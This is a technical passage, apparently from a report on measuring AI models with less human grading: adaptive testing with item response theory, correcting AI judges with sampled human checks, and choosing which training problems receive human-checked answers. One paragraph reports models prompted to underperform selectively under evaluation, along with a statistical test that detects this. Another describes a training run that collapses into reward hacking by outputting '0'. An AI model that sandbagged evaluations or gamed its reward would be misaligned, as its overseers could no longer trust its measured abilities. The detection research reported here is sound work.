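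The frozen response pairs are stored prompts, each with two stored responses. Without knowing that the pairs are old, raters say which response is better and whether each is acceptable. Over six months, a drift like the one on Chatbot Arena would reach about 10 percentage points. Two hundred pairs are enough to detect that, because the standard error of the change would be about 4 points. Over three months the drift would be only 5 points, too close to the standard error to detect reliably. These pairs take up most of the recurring time because only people can show how people's standards have moved, whereas a program can rescore a model against stored answers. An AI judge can also judge the same pairs after every update, at almost no cost, to show whether its standards have moved.

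Items become less useful for measuring ability as models improve and find them too easy. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) found that many MMLU questions no longer challenge 72 models released after June 2024. About 14 items with a 98% pass rate provide as much information about ability as one item with a 50% pass rate. If the anchors cover 6 logits and ability rises by 2 logits a year, about a third of them will become too easy each year. At 20 minutes each, replacing 20 anchors takes roughly 7 hours, but it will probably take longer because the new ones have to be harder. In the extreme case, the AI Security Institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the first Astra models to try it solved it.

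The developer should add new anchors before removing old ones, so that at least one calibration includes both. Retired anchors are still worth keeping to test smaller models and to detect when a new version fails at something its predecessor could do.

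## Using adaptive tests and selective checking to measure a model with less human grading

The human time needed to measure a model is the number of answers people grade multiplied by the time each one takes. A developer can reduce that number in two ways. With an adaptive test, the developer asks the model fewer questions and chooses each one based on how much it should improve the estimate of the model's ability. With selective checking, an AI judge grades every answer and people grade only a sample to see how far off the judge's scores are.

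### The adaptive testing loop

Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing*, trace the idea to Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905. Exams such as the GRE and GMAT use the computerised form. The developer needs a pool of items with calibrated difficulties, and the test then runs in a loop:

1. Start with a guess at the model's ability, usually the average of the models in the calibration.
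2. Pick the unused item with the most Fisher information at that ability.
3. Grade the model's answer and re-estimate its ability from all the answers so far.
4. Stop when the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Under the Rasch model, the log-likelihood of one answer is x(θ − b) − ln(1 + exp(θ − b)), where x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its first derivative with respect to θ is x − p, where p is the predicted chance of success. Its second derivative is −p(1 − p), and the Fisher information is the size of this curvature, p(1 − p). The curvatures of separate answers add up, and the more sharply the total log-likelihood curves, the narrower the range of abilities that fit the answers.

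In the two-parameter item response model, an item's information is a²p(1 − p), where a is the item's discrimination and p is the tested model's chance of success. When a = 1, information peaks at 0.25 for a 50% chance of success and drops to 0.0475 at 95%. Doubling a quadruples the information at any given p.

The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, which sets a minimum test length. A standard error of 0.3 logits requires total information of 11.1. Reaching that takes at least 45 Rasch items, or 234 if the model has a 95% chance of answering each one correctly. With items that have a discrimination of 2, as few as 12 could be enough.

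### Three steps by hand

Suppose a pool has one item at every half logit from −2 to 2. After a single correct answer, the likelihood alone would give the model an infinite ability estimate, so we also assume beforehand that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best estimate of ability is the θ at which the sum of x − p over all answers equals θ, where x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the probability of a correct answer at ability θ.

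| Step | Ability before | Item chosen | Chance of success | Information | Answer | New ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | b = 0 | 50% | 0.250 | Correct | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.40 | b = 0.5 | 48% | 0.249 | Correct | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.76 | b = 1 | 44% | 0.246 | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.76 |

After the first answer, for example, 1 − p equals θ when θ is 0.40. The test has used up the items closest to the current estimate by the fourth item, so that item would have to be a full logit away and its information would be only 0.20. A real pool therefore needs many items at every level of difficulty.

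### Content balancing and exposure limits

Without limits, the selection rule uses a few items too often. Every test starts from the same guess about ability and therefore with the same item, and the rule keeps choosing highly discriminating items. Examiners worry that candidates will tell others about these items. To reduce overuse, they can choose at random among, say, the five most informative items, or cap the share of tests in which an item may appear. For language models, the corresponding risk is that frequently used items leak into training data.

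The rule also ignores subject matter, so a mathematics test could consist mostly of algebra. Content balancing sets a quota for each topic and picks the most informative item from the topic furthest below its quota. Both safeguards make the test somewhat longer because they sometimes exclude the most informative item.

Balancing matters even more if the pool mixes different abilities. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found three largely separate abilities behind eight safety benchmarks: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77), a trade-off that a single adaptive test of "safety" would hide.

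### How much adaptive tests save

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested the method on models still in pretraining. They fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, then gave adaptive tests to saved checkpoints of six other models.

The most informative items changed as training progressed. On HellaSwag, the adaptive test gave early checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter model very easy items and gave later checkpoints harder ones. Reaching a fixed precision took about 20 items at the start of training and more than 80 midway through. A fixed set of items would have been badly matched to the model for much of the run.

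To test validity, Hofmann and colleagues used scores on one benchmark to predict how a model would rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With ten adaptive items, the prediction was off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for accuracy on ten random items. Estimating ability with IRT from ten random items reduced the error to 14.1, so more than half of the gain came from the scoring rather than the choice of items. The choice of items accounted for most of the reduction in noise. With 100 items, fluctuation between checkpoints was 19.8 for plain accuracy, 17.8 for IRT scoring of random items and 6.1 for the adaptive test.

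Adaptive selection also avoided faulty items, because these tend to have low discrimination. A 100-item adaptive test on MMLU contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in a random set.

In the 192-model safety study, ten adaptive items predicted the full score on three of the eight benchmarks with 18–34% less error than ten random items. The advantage shrank to 4–21% with 25 items. With 50 items, random selection did as well as or better than adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

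*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that ten-item adaptive tests reduce cost by 97–99%, but most of that reduction comes from using a small sample. If error falls with the square root of the number of items, ten adaptive items give about the same accuracy as 15 to 23 random ones, and a random sample of that size already reduces cost by more than 90%.

The same calibration can flag suspicious answers for people to review. The researchers told models in a system prompt that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only on some. A model that is cautious only on some items fails easy items while passing harder ones. A statistical test for such patterns caught 90–97% of these runs, but only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout.

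The test also flagged 10% of honest runs. If 5 runs in 100 were selectively cautious, it would flag about 14, and only about a third of those would be real cases. Models trained to hide such behaviour may be harder to catch than models that follow a prompt.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested how well adaptive selection reproduces model rankings on six safety benchmarks. Wherever it could reach a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full results, it cut costs by at least 80%. IRT also separated models with similar raw scores. On one benchmark of 1,000 items, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The highest estimates call for caution because a model that scores 99.9% has failed only one item, so a single grading mistake could change its estimate substantially.

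### An agent in production

These studies compare different models, but a developer more often tests successive versions of one system. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data analysis agent at Meta with tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's main benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. The study calibrated the questions on 287 runs from the first four weeks and tested several shortcuts on 287 later runs.

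| Method | Error with 50 questions | Error with 100 | Error with 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 4.4 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Adaptive, one ability (Rasch) | 6.5 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Fixed set spread over difficulty levels | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | Below 4.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Errors are differences from the full pass rate, in percentage points. With 50 questions, the one-ability test did worse than random selection, probably because questions of similar difficulty can test different skills. The version with several abilities did best, and its error with 200 questions was smaller than the 1.2 points from 300 random ones.

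The team nevertheless deployed the fixed sets. Questions in a fixed set can run in parallel, whereas in an adaptive test each question depends on the grades for earlier ones. Developers can also compare versions on the same questions. Without recalibration, the 200-question fixed set worked almost as well on five other families of agents, with an error of 1.5 points compared with 1.9 for random questions.

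Waiting is a bigger problem when people do the grading. If each grade took a day, a 60-item adaptive test would take two months. A developer could instead choose items in batches of ten, which would shorten the test to about a week but make it somewhat less precise. She and Lin's study used an automatic grader, so the savings were in computing and elapsed time.

### Turning adaptive answers into a benchmark score

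The percentage of adaptively chosen items that a model gets right is a poor measure of its score on the whole benchmark. The test selects items that the model has an even chance of solving, so strong and weak models both end up near 50%.

In this invented example, a benchmark has 60 easy items (b = −2), 20 medium items (b = 0) and 20 hard items (b = 2). Each model answers the 20 items closest to its ability, and the Rasch model predicts its results on the rest.

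| | Weaker model (θ = 0) | Stronger model (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Items asked | 20 medium | 20 hard |
| Correct answers | 10 | 10 |
| Predicted correct answers on the other 80 | 55.2 | 76.5 |
| Estimated benchmark score | 65% | 87% |

She and Lin reconstruct a model's full score by adding its scores on the items asked to its predicted chances of success on the unasked items, then dividing by the total number of items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* instead predicts full scores with a regression fitted on other models.

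Either method can miss a new kind of failure. If an update made the stronger model fail half of the easy items, its true score would drop by 29 points, but a test with only hard items would still give 87%. She and Lin recommend running the full benchmark periodically to measure such errors. Adding a few random items to every adaptive test is a safeguard that requires less grading.

Adaptive tests also need recalibrating for new models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that a stronger model quickly reaches items that none of the models used for calibration solved, and the test can't rank those items by difficulty. She and Lin advise recalibrating after any material change to the model, prompts or tools.

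Calibration requires many models to answer every item. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the later savings make up for this initial work after about 70 model evaluations on a dataset. A developer who tests every checkpoint will soon reach that number, but one who tests four models a year would need about 17 years.

Balkır and colleagues also extend adaptive testing to answers with scores between 0 and 1, such as an AI judge's ratings. They assume that a score with expected value μ has a variance of kμ(1 − μ), so the information each answer gives about a model's ability is approximately μ(1 − μ)/k. The noise factor k is estimated from calibration data, and at k = 0.25 each answer gives as much information as four right-or-wrong answers. The test stops when each model can be confidently ranked above or below its neighbour. Using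 2% of the items, the test produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.75 with the full ranking, compared with 0.62 for random items. But when the scores come from an AI judge, even a perfect result only reproduces the judge's ranking, including its mistakes.

### Correcting an AI judge with a sample of human checks

To find out what human raters would say, the developer can have them grade a random sample and use the differences to correct the judge's average. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The estimate is

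average judge score on all outputs + average of (human score − judge score) on the checked outputs.

Suppose an AI judge accepts 80% of a large set of outputs, and people check a random 100 outputs from the full set. They reject 12 that the judge accepted and accept 4 that it rejected. The judge's acceptance rate on the sample is 8 points too high, so the corrected rate for the full set is 72%.

The correction removes the judge's bias but saves only about a quarter of the human labels, even though the judge is right 84% of the time. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.9 points, compared with 4.5 from the 100 human verdicts alone. Reaching 3.9 without the judge would take about 131 human verdicts.

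### Where the checks should go

A developer can do better by checking more where the judge is less reliable. Divide the outputs into groups, where group h makes up a share W_h of the total, has judge errors with standard deviation σ_h, and gets n_h checks at a cost of c_h each. The variance of the corrected estimate is then approximately

Σ W_h²σ_h²/n_h.

One more check in group h lowers the variance by about W_h²σ_h²/n_h². If a dollar spent in one group lowered the variance more than a dollar spent in another, the developer should move money to the first group. The best allocation therefore makes W_h²σ_h²/(n_h²c_h) equal in every group, which gives

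n_h ∝ W_hσ_h/√c_h.

The number of checks in each group should be proportional to the spread of the judge's errors and inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per check. The average error doesn't affect this number. For example, if a judge overrates every output in a group by exactly 0.2, one check is enough to correct the whole group.

If two equally sized groups have spreads of 0.1 and 0.4 and each check costs the same, the rule assigns 20 of 100 checks to the first group and 80 to the second. The variance is 0.25 × (0.01/20 + 0.16/80) = 0.000625, about 26% lower than the 0.00085 from an even split. If a check in the second group cost four times as much, the rule would divide the checks 1:2 instead of 1:4.

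The gain is modest compared with the loss if the developer misjudges which group has the larger spread. If it is the first group, the 20/80 split gives a variance 139% higher than an even split. A 35/65 compromise lowers the variance by 19% if the developer is right and raises it by only 39% if wrong.

### The cost-optimal rule

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, extend this reasoning to individual outputs and to the total number of outputs worth grading. Each output x has a probability π(x) of a human check. If G is the judge's score and H the human score, the output counts as G when nobody checks it and as

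G + (H − G)/π(x)

when somebody does. Dividing by π(x) makes each checked output stand in for similar outputs that nobody checked, so the average is unbiased.

The best probability of a human check, π(x), is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that output, up to a maximum of 1. Squared error replaces the spread because each output is selected for checking by a separate random draw, so even a constant bias in the judge adds noise.

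If the developer can't tell which outputs the judge will get wrong, every output should have the same chance of a check:

√[(c_G/c_H) × MSE/(Var(H) − MSE)],

where c_G and c_H are the costs of a judge's score and a human score, MSE is the judge's average squared error, and Var(H) is the variance of human scores. With right-or-wrong verdicts, MSE is simply the judge's error rate.

In the example above, Var(H) is 0.72 × 0.28, or 0.20, and the judge's error rate is 16%. If a human label costs 80 times as much as a model's, as in the TikTok study, people should check 22% of outputs. That share falls to 6% if the judge's error rate is 5%. At a 25% error rate, people should grade everything and ignore the judge, because its errors add more noise than its scores remove. These figures assume that the developer can always generate more outputs.

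Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both rules on real data. To estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena prompts within a typical error of 5 points, the targeted rule needed about 40% of the budget required when using only the expensive rater. But the expensive rater was a majority vote of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, not a person. The cheap rater was a smaller model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts, and the settings came from comparisons between other models. A developer with a new task and human raters will rarely start with these advantages.

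The paper's test with human labels measured whether a system's answers were correct and supported by the documents it cited. The researchers first needed 200 labels to estimate the settings. Both rules then beat human grading alone, but targeting checks where the judge was predicted to be wrong added little over giving every answer the same chance of a check. Targeting would often have done much better with perfect knowledge of the judge's errors, so the weakness was in predicting them.

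### When simple sampling is enough

The comparison changes if the developer uses the judge's scores in a simpler way, without modeling the judge's errors. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sort outputs into ten bins by judge score and have people check the same share of each bin. They then average the human scores within each bin and combine those averages, weighted by bin size, into one estimate.

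They replayed this method on human judgments from three preference datasets and on 19 question-answering systems, usually with labels for a quarter of the outputs. Sampling without bins gave a mean squared error 7–62% higher than this method did on the preference datasets, and nearly three times as high for one question-answering system.

Binning and linear correction with the judge's scores mostly provide the same benefit. Without bins, this kind of correction reduced the error on the preference datasets by 5–38%. After binning, even the best possible linear correction would have reduced the error by only another 1.00–5.27%, because outputs in the same bin have similar scores and leave little to correct.

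Moving checks between bins had much larger effects, but sometimes increased the error. Liu and colleagues used the judge's stated probabilities to estimate the variation in each bin, then assigned more checks to the bins with higher estimates. Across the 19 systems, the results ranged from a 49.5% reduction in error to a 71.7% increase.

In the worst case, the judge's probabilities of acceptance were close to 1 for the bin with the highest scores, so the rule cut that bin's checks from 25 to 5, but people accepted only 77% of its answers. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 tests, while making them less extreme reduced it in 20.

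A small pilot sample of human labels could in principle reveal such bins. Allocations based on the pilot alone did worse than those based on judge scores for all 19 systems. Averaging the two allocations did better for 17 of the 19 systems, but for only one of eight preference configurations. Averaging also made the reported uncertainty too small, and nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88–94% of the time.

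More accurate estimates of individual systems didn't always lead to better choices between them. With 250 labels per system, allocating labels by judge uncertainty gave a more accurate estimate than equal shares for 13 of the 19 systems, but it identified the best system less often. With 100 labels per system, it picked the wrong system as best 14% of the time, compared with 10% for equal shares.

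These results are consistent with those of Angelopoulos and colleagues, who compared their rules with human grading that ignored the judge. Liu and colleagues tested two related methods that pick individual outputs. One beat equal shares within bins for only four of the 19 systems, and the other for only seven. Equal shares are therefore a sensible default. Moving checks between groups makes sense once old human labels on similar outputs show where the judge's errors vary most.

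### Why some checks must stay random

Every output needs some chance of being checked, however the developer allocates checks. Suppose a judge is confident about 90% of outputs and wrongly accepts 5% of those. If people check only the other 10%, the acceptance rate will be 4.5 points too high, and adding more checks on the uncertain outputs won't reveal the error. Random checks on confident verdicts are also the only way to notice that a new version of the model has started making mistakes the judge doesn't recognise.

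The chance of checking an output shouldn't be tiny either. If an output has a 1% chance of being checked and the check finds an error, that error counts as 100 errors. Among 1,000 outputs, it moves the estimated error rate by 10 percentage points. With a minimum chance of 5%, the same error would move it by 2 points.

Cheaper kinds of human feedback can replace only some of these checks. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, study a case where people can either supply the true label or, for less money, say which of two AI-generated labels is closer to it. The cheaper answers can make an estimate more precise, but without a meaningful share of true labels, the estimate may never converge to the right value. For instance, when both AI labels are too high, choosing the closer one doesn't show by how much.

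### When raters copy the judge

All these methods assume that human raters grade independently of the judge. If raters accept some of the judge's verdicts without checking them, the measured differences between human and judge grades shrink, and so does the correction based on them.

In the earlier example, the judge accepted 80% of outputs and the corrected rate was 72%. If raters copy the judge half the time, they will find only half its errors and the estimate will be 76%. The reported standard error will also fall, from 3.9 points to 2.8, so the worse estimate will look more precise. More checks from the same raters will reduce the standard error further but won't bring the estimate closer to the true rate.

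Copying also distorts how checks are allocated. Raters have the most reason to copy when an output is difficult, where the judge is often least reliable. Suppose they copy three quarters of the judge's verdicts in the group whose true spread is 0.4, and the judge's errors in that group average zero. The spread will appear to be 0.2, and the rule will cut the group's checks from 80 to 67.

The way developers pay raters can make this worse. A flat fee per verdict rewards speed, and copying is the fastest way to work. A bonus for agreeing with the judge, or with other raters who can see its verdict, rewards copying directly. Hiding the judge's verdict helps, but a rater can still ask another chatbot, which may make the same mistakes as the judge.

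Well-chosen control items with known answers can detect raters who copy a model judge. On random control items, a rater who copies a judge that is 84% accurate will score 84%. If a careful rater scores 90%, it would take roughly 150 items to tell the two apart. Far fewer items are needed if the judge is known to be wrong on them. A copier fails all of these, while a careful rater who catches 80% of such errors has less than a 1% chance of missing three in a row. The developer can collect these items from earlier checks, but they have to look like ordinary work.

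A bonus for catching planted errors pays a rater to check properly only if

s × d × B > e,

where s is the share of planted items, d is the chance that a careful rater catches the error, B is the bonus and e is the value of the time that copying would save. Suppose copying saves seven minutes on a long comparison, which is worth $3.50 at $30 an hour. If one item in ten is planted and a careful rater catches 80% of the errors, the bonus has to be at least $44 per catch. Planting more items allows a smaller bonus, but the expected bonus per comparison still has to exceed $3.50. The threat of losing future work can replace some of that money.

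Incentives can't help raters who can't recognise the judge's mistakes. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people researched each question for about 20 minutes and were still no more accurate than the AI whose answers they had read. For outputs this hard to check, the developer needs raters with more expertise or a task split into parts that raters can judge, and should set c_H in the cost formula to the cost of that better check.

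## Choosing which training problems get a human-checked answer

In RLVR, a human label is a reference answer. A developer with thousands of unanswered problems has to decide which ones people should label, and whether to leave out the rest or train on them using the model's own majority answers as pseudo-labels. Which problems are worth labeling depends partly on what the developer does with the rest.

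### Training on the hardest tenth

A simple rule is to get human-checked answers for the problems the model finds hardest. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) tested this rule in *Hard Examples Are All You Need* by training models with GRPO on a tenth of the available problems. They compared the easiest tenth, the hardest, one near the median difficulty and one chosen at random. Their main dataset was GSM8K, which has 7,473 grade-school word problems for training. They estimated each problem's difficulty by having the model attempt it five times before training. Each training run lasted 1,000 steps, with eight rollouts on one problem per step.

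The table shows gains in test accuracy, in percentage points, and the share of training steps on which the group of rollouts was mixed.

| Problems used | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest tenth | 3 | 8 | 15 | 4–8% |
| Middle tenth | 27 | 24 | 29 | 19–25% |
| Random tenth | 29 | 35 | 36 | 18–22% |
| Hardest tenth | 34 | 39 | 37 | 30–40% |

The hardest tenth beat the easiest by 22 to 31 points, but beat random selection, a developer's realistic alternative, by only 1 to 5 points.

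Pikus and colleagues attribute the result to the share of mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect attempts at a problem, because GRPO learns only from these. The models soon solved the easiest problems on every attempt, so those problems stopped producing mixed groups. Across all their runs, the share of mixed groups accounted for about two thirds of the variation in gains. It can't be the whole explanation, because training on the middle tenth produced slightly more mixed groups than training on the random tenth for all three models but led to smaller gains.

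Timing explains much of the apparent conflict between choosing the hardest problems and choosing problems with pass rates near 50%, as methods such as MoPPS do. MoPPS updates its estimates throughout training, whereas Pikus and colleagues chose their problems once, at the start. A problem that starts at 50% soon becomes easy, while one that starts lower gets near 50% later. If the Rasch model holds and training raises the model's ability steadily by D logits, the problem that produces the largest number of mixed groups has a difficulty D/2 logits above the model's starting ability. Its initial pass rate is 27% for a rise of 2 logits and 12% for a rise of 4.

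The rule also needs problems the model can sometimes solve. The hardest tenth of a grade-school dataset probably qualifies, but the hardest tenth of a research-level one may not. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) excluded its smaller models from a set of graph puzzles because those models solved none of them in 16 attempts.

### What the hardest-tenth result can't show

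Pikus and colleagues recommend spending annotation budgets on hard problems, but their procedure wouldn't have saved any annotation. They found the hardest tenth by scoring about 37,000 attempts against the reference answers to all 7,473 problems. A developer without those answers could use a difficulty predictor instead, but its errors would reduce an already small advantage over random selection.

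The size of the gains is also suspicious. A model that gains 39 points can't have started above 61%, and the other two can't have started above 66% and 63%. Those are low scores for such models on grade-school arithmetic. The models may often have found the right answer but written it in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise, or run out of space before finishing. Training would then raise the score by teaching the format.

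A fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, fits this explanation. It gained 40 points from training on the hardest tenth of problems and 37 from training on the easiest. A model shouldn't learn much mathematics from problems it already solves most of the time, but it could learn how to present an answer.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found this kind of problem when they checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Most reported starting scores well below the official or standardised ones, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than a properly evaluated untrained one. Their review didn't cover the hardest-tenth study, but it would take little compute to score that study's untrained models again with a few worked examples in the prompt, a longer response limit and a more forgiving answer parser. If the starting scores rise to 90%, most of the gain had little to do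 with which problems had answers.

There is only weak evidence that training on the hardest problems improves results on harder tests. Given eight attempts at each of 15 questions from the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-4B solved five before training and six after training on the hardest tenth of problems. Pikus and colleagues describe this one-question gain as meaningfully better generalisation.

Some models also need very few answers. Rahman and colleagues trained a mathematics-specialised Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on just eight problems, and its score on a 500-problem test rose by 30 points before its training reward levelled off. At that step, a run with 2,048 problems was no better on average. The comparison doesn't show what the larger set would add later, and the eight problems came from a pool already filtered using known answers. A Llama model memorised its eight problems after about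 55 steps and gained only 11 points, and Llama models needed at least 512 problems to generalise well. A developer can find out which case applies by first getting answers for a small random batch of problems, training on them, and measuring how much the model improves on new problems.

### How majority answers lead to collapse

The usual way to train on problems without answers is to take a new majority vote at every training step, as *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes. If the most common answer is wrong, training makes the model give it more often and the correct answer less often, so the next vote is more lopsided. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and finds that the share of problems with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. The risk is therefore greatest on hard problems, where a developer most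 wants the model to improve.

In the extreme case, the model stops answering the question. *Co-rewarding* (2025) gives an example in which the model's reasoning steps were correct but it wrote "0" as the final answer, because rollouts that all end in "0" agree and receive the full reward. The training reward was near its maximum while the accuracy of the pseudo-labels fell to almost zero. A developer who watches only the reward would think training was going well.

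Wrong reference answers do much less damage when they stay fixed during training than when they change with the model. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models did nearly as well as with correct ones. Qwen models tolerated 70% wrong answers on mathematics and science. When the researchers instead used majority answers that changed as the model trained, only the mathematics-specialised models improved. Another Qwen model improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps. The feedback between the model and its reference answers seems to do more harm than the errors.

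Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that extra rollouts rapidly reduce majority-vote errors caused by chance, but not errors where the model's most likely answer is wrong.

### The corrective advantage gap

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, a different team, Wang and colleagues, value a human answer by how far it would move the GRPO advantages. They call this distance the corrective advantage gap. If A_i is rollout i's advantage under the true answer and Ã_i is its advantage under the pseudo-label, then

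gap = √(Σ (A_i − Ã_i)²).

Suppose that five of eight rollouts agree on a wrong answer, two are correct, and one gives a different wrong answer.

| Rollouts | Advantage, pseudo-label | Advantage, true answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with the majority answer | +0.77 | −0.58 | 1.35 |
| 2 correct | −1.29 | +1.73 | 3.02 |
| 1 with another wrong answer | −1.29 | −0.58 | 0.71 |

The squares sum to 5 × 1.83 + 2 × 9.14 + 0.51 = 27.9, so the gap is 5.3. If the rollouts' gradients were equal in size and at right angles to one another, the cosine of the angle between the two updates would be 1 − gap²/16, or about −0.75, so the pseudo-label would push the model largely in the wrong direction.

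Now suppose none of the eight rollouts is correct, but five still agree on the same wrong answer. Under the true answer, every rollout scores 0, so all the advantages are 0. The gap is then the size of the pseudo-label's advantages, √8, or about 2.8.

More generally, if m of G rollouts share the wrong majority answer and k others are correct, with k at least 1, then

gap = √(2G(1 + √(mk/((G − m)(G − k))))).

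For eight rollouts, this is always above 4 and peaks at 5.7 when every rollout outside the majority is correct. A problem the model never solves can't exceed 2.8. By this measure, answers are most valuable for problems that the model sometimes solves but usually gets wrong in the same way.

The calculation assumes that the developer would otherwise train on the pseudo-label. If the alternative is to drop the problem, all its advantages are zero, and the gap should be measured from zero. That changes the ranking:

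| Result of eight rollouts | Gap if the alternative is the pseudo-label | Gap if the alternative is dropping the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 5 agree on a wrong answer, 0 correct | 2.8 | 0 |
| 5 agree on a wrong answer, 1 correct | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| 5 agree on a wrong answer, 2 correct | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| 5 agree on the correct answer | 0 | 2.8 |
| All 8 agree on the same answer | 0 | 0 |

If the model never solves a problem, buying the answer has the same effect on the current training update as dropping the problem, which is free. The answer may still become useful if the model starts to solve the problem later. If the majority of the model's attempts agree on the correct answer, buying it adds nothing for a developer who would otherwise have trained on the majority answer, but it helps one who would have dropped the problem. A developer who drops every problem without a checked answer is therefore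 back to looking for problems that the model solves on some attempts and fails on others.

### CARE's two classifiers

Wang and colleagues' method for predicting the gap before buying an answer, Correction-Aware Reliability Estimation (CARE), handles each batch of 64 problems as follows:

1. The model generates eight rollouts per problem, and the majority answer becomes the pseudo-label.
2. One classifier estimates the chance that each pseudo-label is correct. CARE keeps the pseudo-labels it rates most reliable, which are 25% of the batch for the larger models.
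3. For the other problems, a second classifier assumes that the majority is wrong and predicts how many of the remaining rollouts are correct. CARE converts this prediction into an expected gap.
4. CARE buys answers to the problems with the largest expected gaps, up to 20% of the batch, and drops the remaining 55%.
5. The model trains on the bought answers and the kept pseudo-labels, and CARE scales down each pseudo-label's advantages according to its estimated reliability. Both classifiers then learn from the new answers.

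The classifiers are small neural networks that take as input the model's activations, the lengths of its responses and how its answers split between alternatives. The expected gap is an average of the gaps for each possible number of correct rollouts, weighted by the second classifier's probabilities. For example, suppose five rollouts share the majority answer and the classifier gives a 50% chance that no other rollout is correct, 30% that one is and 20% that two are. If the gaps in those cases are 2.8, 4.9 and 5.3, the expected gap is 0.5 × 2.8 + 0.3 × 4.9 + 0.2 × 5.3, or 3.9. Predicting the count of correct rollouts worked better than predicting the gap directly.

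Wang and colleagues trained four models on 17,398 mathematics problems and averaged their accuracy over six benchmarks. Each of the four selection methods chose 20% of the problems in a batch to get human-checked answers. All except CARE trained on majority answers for the other 80%.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 | 15.6 |
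| No human answers | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 26.3 |
| Random problems | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 | 26.2 |
| Most scattered answers (entropy) | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 | 25.5 |
| Largest true gaps | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 | 27.6 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 | 30.1 |
| Human answers to every problem | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 | 30.1 |

CARE came within about a point of full labelling on three of the four models. Getting human-checked answers for randomly chosen problems did no better than getting none, although it supplied thousands of correct answers. Errors in the remaining pseudo-labels seem to have cancelled the benefit.

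These figures may even overstate how well the methods that collapse work. Wang and colleagues aimed to maximise the accuracy of the best checkpoint in a run, and a developer needs a test set with checked answers to identify that checkpoint.

### How much comes from dropping problems

CARE beat the method that used the true gaps, even though CARE was only trying to predict those gaps, so better selection can't explain the result. The likely reason is that CARE also dropped more than half of the problems, while the other methods kept training on every pseudo-label.

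This is clearest for the smallest model, where choosing by the true gap did no better than choosing at random. As an invented example, suppose a weak model's majority answer is wrong on 60% of problems. Correcting the worst 20% of problems leaves 40% of the batch with wrong labels, while correcting a random 20% leaves 48%. Both may be bad enough to cause collapse. If a stronger model is wrong on 30%, choosing by the gap leaves 10% wrong and choosing at random leaves 24%, a much larger difference. Even perfect selection may therefore not help a weak model, because too many wrong labels remain in training.

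Further tests by Wang and colleagues support this explanation. When they removed the pseudo-labelled problems from the competing methods and trained only on problems with human-checked answers, each method improved, and CARE beat most of them instead of all. In another test, they used the known answers to reduce the influence of every problem whose majority answer was wrong almost to zero, while keeping those whose majority answer was correct. On most models, this did about as well as training with all the answers, so a perfect filter might help nearly as much as a full set of labels.

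The third test is a set of logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, CARE used human-checked answers for 20% of each batch and dropped the other 80%, keeping no pseudo-labels. It scored 21.0%, compared with 20.9% for full labelling. Choosing problems at random for human-checked answers and using pseudo-labels for the rest scored 6.4%.

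Selection still helps somewhat, since performance fell when Wang and colleagues replaced the second classifier with a random choice among the doubtful problems. Removing the kept pseudo-labels also reduced performance on all three Qwen models in mathematics. But the published averages don't separate the effect of choosing well from the effect of dropping problems. The fairest simple baseline for CARE is training only on randomly chosen problems with human-checked answers, and a developer should try that before building two classifiers.

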